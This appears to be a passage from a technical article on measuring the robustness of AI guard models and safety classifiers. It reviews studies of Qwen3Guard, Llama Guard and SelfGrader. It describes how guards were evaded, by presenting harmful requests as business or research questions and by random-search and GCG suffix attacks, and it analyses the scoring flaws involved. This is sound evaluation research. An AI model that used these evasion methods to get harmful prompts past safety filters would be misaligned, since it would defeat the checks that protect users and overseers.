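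Only a full enumeration can show whether the 82 remaining texts have evading versions. At the 143 texts a second that Zizzo and colleagues measured for BERT, checking every version of one text takes about 17 minutes, and checking all 82 takes about a day. The enumeration finds evading versions of six of them, which leaves 76 of the 200 texts, so robust accuracy on this sample is exactly 38%. For new texts of the same kind, sampling error adds a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. The result doesn't cover attackers who rewrite whole sentences.

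Determining whether binning helped also requires running the same tests on an unbinned version with the same false-positive rate. Suppose that version keeps 45% accuracy under an ordinary gradient-guided attack and 39% under enumeration. Based on the first gradient-guided attack, binning would appear to double accuracy from 45% to 90%, but the exact figures from enumeration are 39% without bins and 38% with them.

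### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Published tests of guard models often use a fixed list of prompts instead of searching for altered versions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave ten public guard models 1,445 prompts, once each. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study, mostly by presenting harmful requests as ordinary business or research questions. The guards judged users' prompts, not a language model's outputs.

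Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports this comparison for nine of the ten guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that passed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. The overall results for harmful and harmless prompts allow a rough correction, if each guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets:

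| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The fall for Qwen3Guard-8B is real, but most of the apparent fall for Llama Guard 3 8B comes from there being fewer harmless prompts for it to classify correctly. Llama Guard 3 8B caught few harmful prompts in either set.

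Young suggests that some guards' training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new prompts may simply be of a less familiar kind. Either way, the test measures generalisation. Nobody searched for changes that would defeat a particular guard, so an optimised attack could lower accuracy on both sets. Young also cites work in which adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against leading safety-trained language models.

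In the same study, the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven templates Young used to present the prompt, so an evaluator has to hold both the template and the threshold constant. The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether a reply without a verdict counts as a pass or a flag, because two guard models answered the user's request instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

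### SelfGrader and random search

A guard called SelfGrader has been through an optimised attack, with a perfect result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is, usually from 0 to 100. They read the model's probability for each number and calculate the average grade, *m*. They then ask how benign the prompt is and calculate a second average, *b*. SelfGrader blocks the prompt if

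$$s=\tfrac12\,m+\tfrac12\,(100-b)$$

is above 50. The grades are whole numbers but their averages are not, so the score can change slightly with almost any rewording. SelfGrader does ignore all but the 20 or so most likely grades, which adds small jumps but no plateaus. A coarser scale made it weaker, as 11.07% of jailbreak prompts passed with two grades and 2.51% with 101.

The random-search attack repeatedly changes text at the end of the prompt and keeps the changes that bring it closer to its target. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 47.10% of the resulting prompts passed Llama Guard and 29.20% passed a defence called SelfDefend, but none passed SelfGrader.

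Other results from the same study are a reason for caution about that zero. On the same language model, 11.75% of a fixed set of Bengali prompts passed SelfGrader, although nobody had optimised them against it. The comparison is loose because the sets contain different requests, but fixed prompts doing better than an optimised search resembles the warning sign about random sampling. The contrast is larger with another language model, Vicuna-13B, for which SelfGrader used only ten grades. SelfGrader passed 55.20% of hand-written jailbreaks but none of the prompts made by GCG, an attack that follows gradients. However, Zhang and colleagues had optimised the GCG prompts against the chatbot, not against SelfGrader's score, so the failure of those prompts is weak evidence about whether the score can be fooled.

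Zhang and colleagues describe the random search as a search for text that makes the token "0" more likely. Zero is the safest grade for maliciousness but the most dangerous for benignness. A prompt graded 0 on both scales would have an *s* of 50, so making "0" more likely does not reliably lower the score. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because even a perfect search for it may not defeat the defence. A search for text that lowers *s* itself would be a fairer test, especially if the evaluators also plotted the pass rate against the number of queries and ran a verdict-only search.

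Evaluators could test a guard's robustness without writing any harmful prompts by attacking a version that blocks harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues adapted the SelfGrader guard to block medical questions by changing its instructions and examples. The share of questions it blocked from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 0.42% to 94.31%. An attack on this version would only have to get an ordinary exam question past the guard.
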